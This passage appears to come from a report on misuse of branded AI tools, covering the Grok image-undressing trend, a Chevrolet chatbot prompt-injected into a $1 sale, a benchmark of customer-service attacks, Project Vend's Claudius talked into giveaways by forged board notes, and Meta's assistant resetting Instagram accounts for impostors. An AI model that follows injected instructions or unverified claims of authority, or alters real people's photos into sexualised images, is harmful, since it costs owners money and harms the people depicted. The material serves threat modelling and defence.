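Coca-Cola moved from printed words to generated pictures in 2023. *Create an AI-Powered Holiday Card, Courtesy of Coca-Cola* (2023), from the convenience-shop trade association NACS, announced a greeting-card generator for more than 40 markets. Users could combine the company's Santa Claus, polar bears and lorries with their own prompts, then download the cards, email them or post them on social media. According to Trend Hunter's *AI Holiday Card Generators*, the generator was part of a campaign called Create Real Magic and ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and image model DALL-E 2.

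This design was more careful than a blank text box. Users first chose a style, a subject and a scene from menus, which kept most cards close to what the company had in mind. A post on the design blog Bootcamp describes the same menus, plus an extra option, but says it was still "easy to hack" the brand's images and calls the site a playground for mischief. The post is one user's account of trying to misuse the tool, so it can't show that many people did. It does suggest that preset choices protect a brand only as far as the least restricted input on the page, and NACS confirms that the tool accepted users' prompts.

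Coca-Cola let people use its own characters, but Microsoft's Image Creator, part of its search engine Bing, let them use other companies' characters. 404 Media reported that users had been making fake film posters with Disney and Pixar logos since at least May, shortly after the tool's launch. In October, pictures styled as a Pixar film about Hitler and the Holocaust spread from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and went viral. Others used the tool to make racist images, although Microsoft's rules prohibited hate speech.

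Microsoft briefly blocked prompts containing the word "Disney", which 404 Media likened to playing whack-a-mole with keywords. A ban like this checks only the prompt, and an image model trained on thousands of Pixar stills can produce Pixar-like images even when the prompt doesn't name the studio. The ban would also have blocked a parent who wanted a Disney-themed birthday invitation.

The fake Pixar posters damaged Disney much more than Microsoft, even though Microsoft's users made them with Microsoft's product. A poster shows Pixar's name, so someone who sees it on a message board has little reason to think of Microsoft. An awkward chatbot reply nearly always appears under the name of the firm that deployed the chatbot, but a generated image can embarrass any brand or person the model can draw.

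### Grok and the people in the photographs

The worst documented case involves Grok, the xAI chatbot that realfood.gov sent its visitors to. xAI both trains the model and offers it to the public, so there is no separate deployer whose instructions a user might get around. Grok also has an account on X, Musk's social network. Users could ask Grok in a reply to change somebody's photo, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly in the same conversation, where the person in the photo and their followers could see it.

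Most of the requests were for Grok to show women and girls in bikinis or transparent clothing. Some users wanted sexualised poses, and others had it add blood and bruises. The first cases surfaced in May 2025. The practice had become a trend by late December and drew worldwide attention in the first days of January 2026. One target was Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children. She said users had made sexualised images from her photos, one of which showed her as a child.

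Several organisations tried to measure how often people used Grok to make sexualised images, but they counted different things. Reuters watched requests to Grok for ten minutes on 2 January and found 102 attempts to put women in bikinis, or about 600 an hour. Bloomberg published an analysis of the 24 hours from 5 to 6 January that put the figure at 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, or roughly 160,000 in the day. That was 84 times the combined output of the five largest deepfake websites.

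Several things could explain why the second figure is about eleven times the first. Bloomberg's category was broader, the trend may have grown in three days as the news spread, and ten minutes is a very short sample. "Sexually suggestive" also leaves room for judgement. But even the lower rate would mean more than 14,000 attempts a day, and it counts only one kind of request.

Another analysis covered 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. About 2 per cent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, and 30 of those images showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. Researchers have to judge age from appearance, so the percentage is approximate.

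These counts leave out most of what people made in private. Wired reported that Grok's separate website and app were producing much more graphic material than X was. The Paris non-profit AI Forensics recovered 800 items and found that almost a tenth showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity. That share may not hold for all of Grok's output, because the recovered items weren't a random sample.

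The company acted in steps, and each step left another way in:

| Date in 2026 | What changed | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Grok's X account stopped making images for people who didn't pay | Anyone could use the "Edit image" feature on X, or Grok's website and app |
| 14 January | xAI announced that X users could no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing | Verified X users, and people on the website and app, could still do it |
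| 19 March | The website and app limited the image feature, Imagine, to subscribers | Paying users kept the feature |

In June, Wired found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

When people can reach the same model in several ways, fixing one of them mostly moves people to another. Chipotle seems to have had a small version of this problem with Pepper's chat window and the server behind it. Grok's payment rule is also an odd safeguard. It may discourage some people, and it ties an account to a bank card, but it doesn't stop a paying customer from making an image that undresses a stranger. Grok's notice to people without a subscription included a link to buy one.

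Musk's public comments didn't suggest urgency. On 2 January he posted that he couldn't stop laughing at a picture of a toaster in a bikini. On 14 January, a week after Wired published the AI Forensics findings, he said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. That denied only nudity, while many of the complaints were about children in bikinis or see-through clothes. X said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and some of the people in the pictures sued.

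X was right that users had asked for these pictures, and many users plainly meant to humiliate someone. But there is little sign that they had to trick the tool. For more than half a year after the first reports, the feature still took a photo and followed the user's instruction. People in the other cases embarrassed a tool's owner, but here they mostly used the tool for what it could do, and the owner's embarrassment was secondary to what happened to the women.

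### What the user could control

The narrowest input in these cases was a name or 18 characters of text, and the widest was a photograph with an open request. The owner's embarrassment did not grow with the user's freedom. The Moderate Party's users could change only a name, yet the result may have been more humiliating than anything a Coca-Cola customer could make with menus and a prompt. The embarrassment depended on how much the owner had already put into the picture. Kristersson's invitation and Lineker's thanks endorsed whoever the user added, so almost any bad choice would produce a scandal, whereas a Coca-Cola polar bear endorses nobody in particular.

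How much harm users can do to other people depends a lot on how much freedom the tool gives them, and probably most on whether they can upload a photograph. A generator that works only from text can usually draw a recognisable likeness only of someone who appears many times in its training data, which in practice means someone famous. If the tool accepts photos, a user can target a classmate or a colleague. Grok altered the body of the person in the photo, while Walkers' software only placed the photo in a frame, so the worst a user could do to a private person was to show Lineker waving their picture.

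The owners also had different ways to put things right. The Moderates could end most of their trouble by switching the tool off, because the person in the video was their own leader and the party was the target of the joke. Walkers could apologise, although the videos stayed in circulation. Neither remedy does much for a woman whose altered photo has been copied by strangers. She may not know the picture exists, and if she sees it without the original post, she may be unable to tell which company's tool made it.

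## What happens when the tool can spend money or change accounts?

A rude poem or an offensive picture does harm when people see it. A tool that can also make sales, issue refunds or edit records may do harm that nobody notices for weeks, because the result is a changed database entry. It matters a great deal whether the tool can carry out an action or only say that it will.

### A car for a dollar

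In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a software entrepreneur, opened the chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California. The vendor Fullpath had built it on ChatGPT, and other visitors had already got it to write computer code. Bakke sent a message that replaced the dealer's instructions with his own. He then asked for a Chevrolet Tahoe, which normally costs well over $50,000, and said his budget was one dollar. The chatbot accepted the deal and called it legally binding. Bakke posted the exchange on X, where it went viral, and the dealer took the chatbot down.

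This direct prompt injection worked completely, but Bakke got no car, because someone at the dealership would have had to draw up the papers and hand over the keys, and nobody there was going to do that for a dollar. Whether such an offer binds the company is a question for the courts.

A smaller demand might have been more dangerous. If a customer showed a salesperson a screenshot in which the chatbot took $1,500 off a used car, the salesperson might well honour the discount to avoid an argument, and the dealer might never find out that the customer had tricked the chatbot into offering it.

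### How often do models agree to such things?

Bakke's post describes one success, so it can't show how often such messages work. Zhang (2025), of the University of Washington, tried to measure this rate in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*. Zhang wrote system prompts for ten customer-service chatbots, most of them under the names of real companies such as Delta, Hilton and Best Buy. One chatbot represented a car dealer with a single used Tesla to sell, at a target price of $38,800. The prompts told the models to be friendly or agreeable and to follow company policy, and about half also told them to protect the company's revenue.

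Zhang paired these with 100 messages in which a customer asks for something they have no right to, such as a waived fee, a price cut or somebody else's records. In some, the customer claimed to be a person in authority. Others disguised the request, split it into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put together, added pressure or nonsense text, or told the model to drop its rules.

Five models answered each message once, which made 500 replies. Two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, then scored every reply from 0 (flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). An attack counted as a success if the score was at least 4.

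The rates below include a statistical adjustment for differences between the ten chatbots and between the two judges. The adjustment probably changed the rates little, since every chatbot received the same messages and had the same judges.

| Model | Attack success rate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
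| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

GPT-5 did much worse than the older GPT-4o, so a deployer can't assume that a newer model will be harder to cheat. Newer models have since replaced all five, and the ranking is a poor guide to how they would do. Splitting the request into pieces was the most effective technique, at 26 per cent. Telling the model to drop its rules was the least effective, at 10 per cent, perhaps because model providers have trained against it the longest.

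The differences between kinds of business were larger still. Attacks succeeded 56 per cent of the time on the airline's chatbot and 28 per cent of the time on the hotel's. The success rate was between 13 and 17 per cent for the bank, the car dealer and the electronics shop, and between 2 and 6 per cent for the housing site, the healthcare portal and the second-hand marketplace.

The ranking is weak evidence about airlines in general. It probably depends less on the industry than on what Zhang's customers asked for. Airline staff waive fare differences every day, whereas many of the healthcare messages asked for patients' records, which models learn in training to protect. The airline's prompt also required goodwill gestures to stay within caps but gave no figure, so the model couldn't tell whether a waiver was allowed. And each business's rate is based on about ten messages.

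Zhang's benchmark counts promises like the Chevrolet dealer's as successes, so it measures how often a model makes them, not how much money a company would lose. In the examples Zhang gave the judges, a chatbot scores 4 if it agrees to send a private client list but adds that it doesn't have access to it. It scores 5 if it carries out the request, but Zhang had connected no tools, so a chatbot that announced a refund hadn't issued one.

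Real customers might succeed more or less often than these rates suggest. They would succeed less often wherever ordinary software checked the refund before paying it. They might succeed more often because Zhang scored only the chatbot's first reply, whereas a customer who is refused can rephrase the request, invent a sick relative or come back the next day.

The scoring also has some weaknesses. The printed instructions give the judges a scale from 0 to 5 in one place and from 0 to 1 in another. The intervals for the models are probably too narrow, because the method treats two judges' scores for the same reply as independent evidence. Zhang recommends checking AI judges against a sample scored by humans, but reports no such check. The finding that a dishonest customer can often get a model to agree to something improper is still believable, because the two judges ranked the techniques in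 nearly the same order and the Chevrolet exchange was not a fluke.

### 18,000 cups of water

Staff act on the orders a drive-through system enters, so the system does more than make promises. Taco Bell had put a voice ordering system into more than 500 American restaurants by August 2025, when a video of a man ordering 18,000 cups of water went viral. BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* says that he "seemingly crashed the system", though most retellings omit that qualifier.

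A prank order for 18,000 waters may not have crashed Taco Bell's drive-thru AI. BroBible's *Taco Bell Reconsidering A.I. In Drive-Thrus After Backlash And Viral Pranks* reports that the order failed and an employee took over. The prank caused the chain some embarrassment, but it gave away no water. Smith (2025), in *18,000 Waters*, argues that what people call a crash in these videos is a safeguard, which passes an absurd order to a human who can tell whether it is a joke. Smith was interpreting the video from outside, and Taco Bell doesn't seem to have explained whether a rule on order size triggered the handover or a listening employee stepped in.

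Taco Bell's system also failed with customers who weren't trying to trick it. In another video, with 21.5 million views on Instagram, a man orders a large Mountain Dew and the system keeps asking what he would like to drink with it. McDonald's had withdrawn its drive-through AI the year before over similar mistakes, including adding bacon to an ice cream and ordering hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets that a customer didn't want. An unwanted order for nuggets is more likely to cost a restaurant money than an order for 18,000 cups of water, because it is small enough that the kitchen may start cooking it.

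Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, said that the company would think carefully about where to use the technology, and that humans are sometimes better at taking orders when a restaurant is busy. The company also said that the system had successfully processed two million orders, and it kept using voice ordering. By July 2026, Omilia's voice ordering system had reached more than 890 Taco Bell restaurants in 38 states, according to *Taco Bell expands use of Omilia voice AI in US drive-throughs* (Ellichipuram, 2026).

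That growth is weak evidence that the chain solved the problem of pranks, because the system in the video may not be the one that Taco Bell expanded. The trade site Restaurant Dive describes a separate system, which Taco Bell's parent company Yum developed with the chip maker Nvidia in 2025 and put into about 500 restaurants before slowing the rollout that August.

### Shops that AI agents run

At a drive-through, a person still handles the order before it reaches the customer. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, gave a model much more control in an experiment called Project Vend. Willison's *Project Vend* describes the first version, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, ran a small vending machine in Anthropic's office with instructions to make a profit. It could search the web, take notes, set prices and talk to customers on the messaging service Slack.

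Claudius lost money. Staff goaded it into selling them tungsten cubes, a heavy novelty item, at a substantial loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second version, for which the company switched to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave Claudius software that showed what each item had cost. Claudius could now also send payment links to collect the money before ordering, but it still had to ask a human before buying anything.

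Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent named Seymour Cash, which had to approve Claudius's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of items given away fell by half. But Seymour refused more than a hundred requests to go easy on customers and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so some of the generosity had only shifted from discounts and free items to refunds and credits.

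Anthropic's explanation is that the manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model and shared its blind spots. A story that convinces one copy will often convince the other, so a second copy is a weaker check than it seems. Claudius did better when Anthropic made it look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Better prompts also helped, but the staff who were its customers had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement would last with new customers.

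Some staff had moved on to other tricks. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee told Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a certain name. Claudius accepted this, confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive, and announced that a human employee called Mihir now ran the business. The people overseeing the experiment had to step in. In another case, both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius had no way to tell whether the engineer who proposed the contract knew this.

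Anthropic then lent the shop to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters tested both versions. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) quotes the Journal on how Rob Barry, its director of data journalism, told Claudius that it was breaking an obviously invented company rule about disclosing people's identities. Barry demanded that the machine stop charging, and every price dropped to zero.

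The manager didn't prevent a second giveaway. In the Journal's account, which the Greek newspaper To Vima carried, another journalist gave Claudius a document on the shop's legal status and forged notes of a board meeting. According to the notes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who eventually accepted it, and everything was free again. According to the Journal's headline, the loss was hundreds of dollars.

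Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have broken down because its context window, the limited amount of text a model can work from at once, had filled up. That may have contributed, but Claudius had also accepted an unsupported story about a vote in Anthropic's own office, and even a model with a fresh context window can't phone the board to check what it is told.

A determined and amused group of people got these results from models that are now old. Anthropic had deliberately added no special defences against jailbreaks, so a product with such defences might have resisted longer. The customers were also unusually free to experiment, because they didn't risk police involvement or losing an account. But the losses stayed small because Claudius had access to little more than a fridge of snacks and a human still approved its purchases.

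### Instagram accounts

In March, Meta (2026) announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the assistant would act for people with account trouble as well as advise them, including by resetting their passwords. Meta was rolling it out to people who couldn't log in, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada. Meta trains its own models, so it was both the model provider and the deployer.

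At the end of May the Instagram account of Barack Obama's White House, unused since 2017, began posting pro-Iranian messages and insults aimed at Donald Trump. Attackers had also taken over the accounts of the Space Force's most senior enlisted member and of the cosmetics chain Sephora. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram Accounts* reported that they had simply asked Meta's AI assistant for access. Instructions were spreading on the messaging service Telegram. Money was a motive as well as politics. The hackers claimed to have seized short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

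The attackers lied about who they were, as fraudsters have long done to staff on telephone helplines. They didn't override any instructions or get round any safety rules, and the assistant did the job Meta had given it.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the incident to a bug in a separate part of the system. The software that handled the reset did not properly confirm that the person asking owned the account. Meta says the AI tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended".

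The figures vary with what each source counts:

- Meta reported 20,225 people affected, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026).
- SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that the true number may be lower, because some of those resets may have come from the accounts' rightful owners.
- Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, drew on internal Meta documents, which give 34,000 accounts affected, about 20,000 of them breached, and more than 3,500 with their usernames changed.

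The gap between 34,000 and 20,000 may consist largely of accounts with two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. Meta wrote in its letter that a reset let an attacker in only where the owner had not switched this on, and the hackers said the same on Telegram. If so, a long-standing security check unrelated to the chatbot protected roughly 14,000 accounts.

It isn't clear how long the attacks went unnoticed. Maine's listing dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later, but Isaac and Tan write that the hackers found the bug in May. Meta's March announcement had described another AI system that, in early tests, stopped an account takeover by linking a login from a new location to a password change and profile edits. Either that system wasn't monitoring these accounts or it missed thousands of takeovers. People also have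 little reason to post about a stolen account with few followers, whereas a video of Darth Vader swearing reached X within hours of the character's arrival in Fortnite.

The accounts of what Meta did next are hard to reconcile. Meta wrote in its letter that it disabled the AI-assisted tool on the day it found the problem, and would repair the check before relaunching it. The internal documents record a decision "to leave all products on" and pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password. Both accounts can be true if that experiment was the tool, but neither the letter nor Isaac and Tan make clear whether it was. Meta also had a reason to keep the assistant. By its own count, automated support had raised the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30 per cent in a year. In early June it introduced a similar agent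 for other businesses, which can book appointments and complete transactions for their customers.

Security experts disagreed with Meta about where the fault lay. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, Schneier (2026) wrote that Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that there were many others and no way to block them as a class. He considers chatbots too untrustworthy for this job. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that the failure "wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

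Stone's defence is accurate but incomplete, and it supports much of Schneier's case. If the check had worked, lying to the assistant would have gained attackers nothing. That is a reason to give the assistant's judgement no weight in deciding who owns an account, and to ask why the missing check went unnoticed when anyone could try the chat. A human on a helpline might have wondered why so many people were suddenly asking for the same thing, though human staff fall for impostors too. Schneier's conclusion may be too strong if he means that chatbots should have no part in account recovery. A chatbot that explains the steps and collects the details does little harm, provided other software decides whether the request goes through.

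### What the model cannot check

Suppose a shopper tells a kettle shop's chatbot that a £40 kettle arrived broken and that a manager has approved a £200 refund. If the chatbot has no tools, the worst it can do is write that the money is on its way. The shopper may hold the shop to that promise, but no money has moved and staff can still refuse the refund.

If the chatbot can make tool calls, the same conversation may end with a request to the payment system that names the order and the amount. The payment system can look up the order and confirm that the kettle cost £40, that the order belongs to the logged-in account, and that the shop hasn't already refunded it. It can then reject the £200 request however persuasive the shopper was, because it never receives the conversation.

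The model has only text to go on, whether that is the shopper's claim about the manager or the forged vote of the vending machine's board. A more capable model will detect more of the clumsy lies, but it still can't distinguish a true statement from a false one that would read the same. Making it reject more doubtful claims will also turn away more honest customers.

Giving a model the facts in its text helps with honest mistakes more than with cheating. Anthropic let Claudius see what it had paid for each item, which reduced the number of sales at a loss. But the software still allowed a price of zero, and Barry got one by making up a rule. Similarly, an instruction in the system prompt never to refund more than the purchase price only makes a bad refund less likely, whereas a working limit in the payment system makes any refund above it impossible. Meta's check outside the model failed,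 so these checks need as much testing as the model does.

Software can't check some claims, such as whether a kettle arrived broken, and neither can a human clerk. Shops have always paid some false claims because disputing claims from honest customers costs more. But a chatbot can receive the same false claim from thousands of people at once, and anyone who finds a story that works can publish it, as the Instagram attackers did on Telegram.

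Some actions are also much harder to undo than others. A shop can usually cancel a wrongful order before it ships, and can sometimes get a refund back. Meta could cancel the reset links and lock the stolen accounts until their owners proved who they were. But it could not undo the loss of privacy if the attackers had read people's private messages, and it told the authorities that it didn't know what, if anything, they had seen.

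## Who would attack a given tool, and what could they gain?

The people who took over Instagram accounts wanted usernames they could sell. DPD's customer wanted his parcel and, when he couldn't get it, wanted to amuse himself. A deployer can anticipate many such people before launch by writing a threat model, which describes who might attack the tool, what they want, how they could get it and what it would cost. A page is probably enough for a small shop's chatbot.

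### Writing a threat model

1. List what there is to lose. For most branded tools this is the owner's name and money, any personal data the tool can reach, the computing bill, and the safety or privacy of people who never open the tool.
2. List who might want to cause those losses, and why.
3. Find every way in. Besides the chat box, this includes the server behind it, the web pages and reviews the tool reads, and the logins that staff and the vendor use.
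4. Estimate the effort. Does the attacker need an account or technical skill, or has somebody already published instructions?
5. Write down what would happen if the attack worked, who would notice, and whether the owner could undo it.
6. Rank the threats by likelihood and cost, and decide which to fix and which to live with.

Ranking attacks requires a way to score them. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a study of attacks on AI assistants, scored the financial, operational, safety and privacy impact of each attack and kept only the highest score. This is sensible because an attack that costs £5 but reveals somebody's home address shouldn't be rated as mild just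 because the financial loss is small. Reputation isn't one of the four impacts, so the owner of a branded tool would have to add it.

The score applies to the whole system, not just the model inside it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a deployment by its model, the text the software assembles for the model, its data, its tools, its authority to act, and the people overseeing it. The survey defines risk as R = f(E, F, I, D, O), where E is exposure (how many people and documents can reach the system), F is how feasible an attack is, I is impact, D is how mature the defences are, and O is observability (how easily the owner would see an attack). The formula doesn't specify how to combine the five factors, so it is really a checklist, but it usefully includes observability, which people easily forget.

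*LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the threat of someone wasting a system's computing budget in two scenarios, and the rating was higher when the attacker needed no special access. A shop that lets anyone chat without logging in has made a design choice not to require special access, perhaps without realising it.

Pinacho-Davidson, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots*, score harm to the organisation, its users and third parties separately. They rate a harm as riskiest when it happens without an attack, less risky when a user has to ask for it, and least risky when it takes an advanced technique such as prompt injection. They also raise the score for sensitive sectors and for children and older users, so wrong advice about a safe dose of paracetamol counts for more than a bad tip about a video game.

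How likely an attack is depends on what the attacker could gain as well as how easy it is. Few people bother with an attack that gains them nothing, even if it is easy, while a criminal may spend weeks on a difficult attack if it is profitable.

### People who want a laugh or an audience

Trying to get round a chatbot's refusal is fairly common. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used ChatGPT or something similar at least weekly in the summer of 2024. About a quarter had tried to get an answer that the assistant had refused to give, or roughly two-thirds of the 350 or so who had ever been refused.

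Respondents gave entertainment, testing the limits and wanting the information as reasons about equally often. One was writing a book and needed a gory scene. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most of this better than "jailbreaking" does. Their figure is self-reported and probably too high for a shop's chatbot, since few people would ask one for a gory scene. But it suggests that an owner should expect ordinary customers to test a tool's limits.

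Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in the weeks after ChatGPT came out. They included research scientists, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Most did it in their own time out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody exposed the models' weaknesses, and some hoped it would lead to a job. Attention mattered too, and one interviewee's ChatGPT parody was seen by about 100,000 people. All of them denied any wish to do harm, which is not surprising, because Inie and colleagues found them through public forums and personal recommendations, and people who attack models to steal don't usually volunteer for interviews.

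Apart from the professionals, most interviewees spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. A bored customer would probably spend less, but could copy an attack that someone else had found. ChipotlAI Max's page gave step-by-step instructions, according to Gizmodo. A tool's owner should therefore estimate how much effort it takes to copy an attack as well as to invent one.

One interviewee argued that a rude answer in a private chat harms nobody if only the person who provoked it sees it. That is mostly right for a general-purpose assistant, but the owner of a branded tool also has to worry about screenshots, and some tools show their output to other people. The same interviewee knew of a website that made illustrated children's stories, and said somebody had manipulated it into producing pictures of people with their heads cut off.

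In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a study in which a chatbot talked with people who had posted toxic comments, those who tried to troll the chatbot quickly got bored and gave up. This is some evidence that dull replies discourage trolls, but these conversations presumably had no audience. A streamer with thousands of viewers has more reason to persist.

Angry customers often start with a real complaint, so a working way to reach a human would remove much of their motive. Journalists have no grievance and want an answer worth printing. The owner's launch announcement is probably a good guide to what they will try first, because when a company promises a safe or unbiased tool, an unsafe or biased answer makes a story. The Swedish broadcaster TV4 made its point using only a name.

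Political opponents also want something they can publish, but they gain more from it. A rival's supporters may spend days trying to make a tool produce one sentence that its owner would never say, and that sentence is most useful to them just before a vote.

### People who would rather the owner didn't notice

Most people who try to cheat a tool that pays refunds are probably bargain hunters, and many of them wouldn't think of themselves as attackers. Somebody who gets a £15 refund for groceries that arrived in perfect condition has no reason to post about it. The man who "bought" a Chevrolet for a dollar told everybody because it was a joke, but a customer who expected to keep the discount would have kept quiet.

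People who want free computing may share the trick or keep it quiet. Some enjoy the joke, but anyone who relies on a shop's chatbot to write code every day would lose it as soon as the shop found out. Criminals want data, accounts or the use of a trusted name, and they work in secret. Security researchers may use the same techniques, but then they tell the owner. They may do it for reputation, a fee or interest in the problem.

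A threat model that someone writes from news stories will therefore have too many rude poems in it and too few small, quiet losses.

### McDonald's and the password 123456

In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry looked into McHire, a recruitment site that 90 per cent of McDonald's franchisees use, after seeing complaints on Reddit that its chatbot gave nonsensical answers. The bot, Paradox.ai's Olivia, collects applicants' contact details and the shifts they can work, and gives them a personality test. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, on ian.sh, describes how Carroll and Curry applied for a job and then tried prompt injection on Olivia. It didn't work, because the bot seemed able to give only a fixed set of replies.

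They went to the restaurant owners' login page, noticed a small link for Paradox.ai's staff, and typed 123456 as both the username and the password. That made them administrators of a test restaurant. While looking at their own test application, they saw that the site fetched it by a number, which was about 64 million. When they tried a lower number, the site returned another applicant's name, email address, phone number and postal address, and a token for logging in as that person and reading the whole chat. The server had checked that the visitor was logged in, but not that the visitor had any right to that record, a flaw programmers call an insecure direct object reference.

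The review took a few hours. Paradox.ai had published no contact for reporting security problems, so the two had to email people there more or less at random. The password stopped working within two hours of the first report, and Paradox.ai confirmed a full fix the following evening.

The exposure is confirmed, but its size is less certain. The figure of 64 million applicants seems to come from the numbering of the records. According to SC Media, Paradox.ai said most of the chat records held no personal information. The company also said the researchers had viewed only five chats with candidates' details, and that its records showed no other outsider using the account. Nobody has shown that criminals took the data.

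According to Paradox.ai, nobody had logged into the account since 2019, and annual penetration tests (attacks that a company commissions on its own systems) had missed it (Krebs on Security, 2025). Krebs on Security also reports that malware stole a Paradox.ai developer's passwords in June 2025, including a seven-digit one that he had used for the accounts of several other large clients. Paradox.ai said few of the stolen passwords still worked.

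Both flaws that Carroll and Curry found were outside the language model. A team that considered only what applicants might type to Olivia would have been right about the chat but wrong to call the tool safe. Guessing a password, which takes seconds, exposed far more than any conversation with the bot could have. The case doesn't show that prompt injection is harmless, since Olivia resisted it because it could say very little, and newer tools usually write their own replies.

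### What the public frameworks cover

A deployer can check its draft against several public frameworks, though none of them covers the whole problem.

The best-known list of security risks for applications that use language models is the top ten from OWASP, an open community of security specialists. OWASP (2026) said it had tested its experts' opinions against real incidents for the new edition. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account by the security vendor Invicti, a vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

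Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, and it stayed first in the final ranking, although the incident record alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that defenders work hard on it, so fewer attacks succeed. That may be right, but the low count may have a simpler cause. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in software products, and nobody files an entry when a shopper talks a chatbot into a discount. A low count in those databases is therefore weak evidence that a branded tool is at low risk.

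By contrast, misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the record. It mostly concerns honest errors, so an owner who worries only about attackers will miss it. Two other changes matter for branded tools. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than is safe, rose from sixth to third, and unbounded consumption, which includes running up the owner's computing bill, rose from tenth to sixth.

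Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues criticised an earlier edition of the list for covering vulnerabilities rather than risks. The criticism still largely holds, because the list helps a deployer work out what can go wrong in the software, but not who would bother to attack it or how much harm an attack would do. Their own method leaves out excessive agency as untypical of a standalone chatbot, which is reasonable for a tool that only answers questions but not for one that resets passwords.

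ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. By autumn 2025 it held 66 techniques and had a new field for the strength of the evidence behind each one. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) labels a technique "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, which helps with estimating how likely an attack is. MITRE (2026) now updates the catalogue monthly and has expanded its coverage of language models and agents. The consultancy Thoughtworks values ATLAS as a shared vocabulary and says that teams without one overlook risks or just tick boxes (*MITRE ATLAS*, 2026). The catalogue is most useful against skilled attackers and less useful against casual misuse, such as typing a dictator's name into a form.

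NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI is the broadest of these. It names 12 risks, including false information, hateful or dangerous content, privacy and abusive images, and attributes many of them to human "abuse, misuse, and unsafe repurposing". One of the 12 includes poor vetting of suppliers, which fits McHire better than anything about prompts. The list omits embarrassment to the owner and money lost to false refunds, and the suggested actions mainly concern governance, labelling the origin of content, testing before launch and disclosing incidents. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, NIST is revising the wider framework, but the July 2024 profile for generative AI is still current. A separate cybersecurity profile for AI is still a draft, according to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*.

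### A supermarket assistant

Suppose a supermarket chain puts an assistant on its website. Anyone can ask it about products, and it reads customers' reviews to answer. Customers who log in can also ask about an order or get a refund of up to £20 for food that arrived damaged. A vendor runs the assistant, and staff at both companies can read the chats. The assistant handles 400,000 conversations a month.

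The figures below are invented for the example. A real owner would take them from its refund records, its model provider's bills and its insurer. Multiplying likelihood by cost gives the loss to expect in an average year.

| Threat | Likelihood in a year | Cost if it happens | Expected yearly cost | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers make false claims within the £20 limit | 9,600 claims | £10 each | £96,000 | 1 |
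| An outsider gets in through a staff or vendor login and copies records | 1 in 50 | £4 million | £80,000 | 2 |
| A customer uses the assistant to read other people's orders | 1 in 50 | £2.5 million | £50,000 | 3 |
| The refund limit fails and the trick spreads | 1 in 20 | £600,000 | £30,000 | 4 |
| Instructions in a review send shoppers to a fraudulent site | 1 in 20 | £300,000 | £15,000 | 5 |
| A ridiculous or offensive answer goes viral | 1 in 2 | £20,000 | £10,000 | 6 |
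| Someone uses the assistant for free computing | 1 in 4 | £16,000 | £4,000 | 7 |
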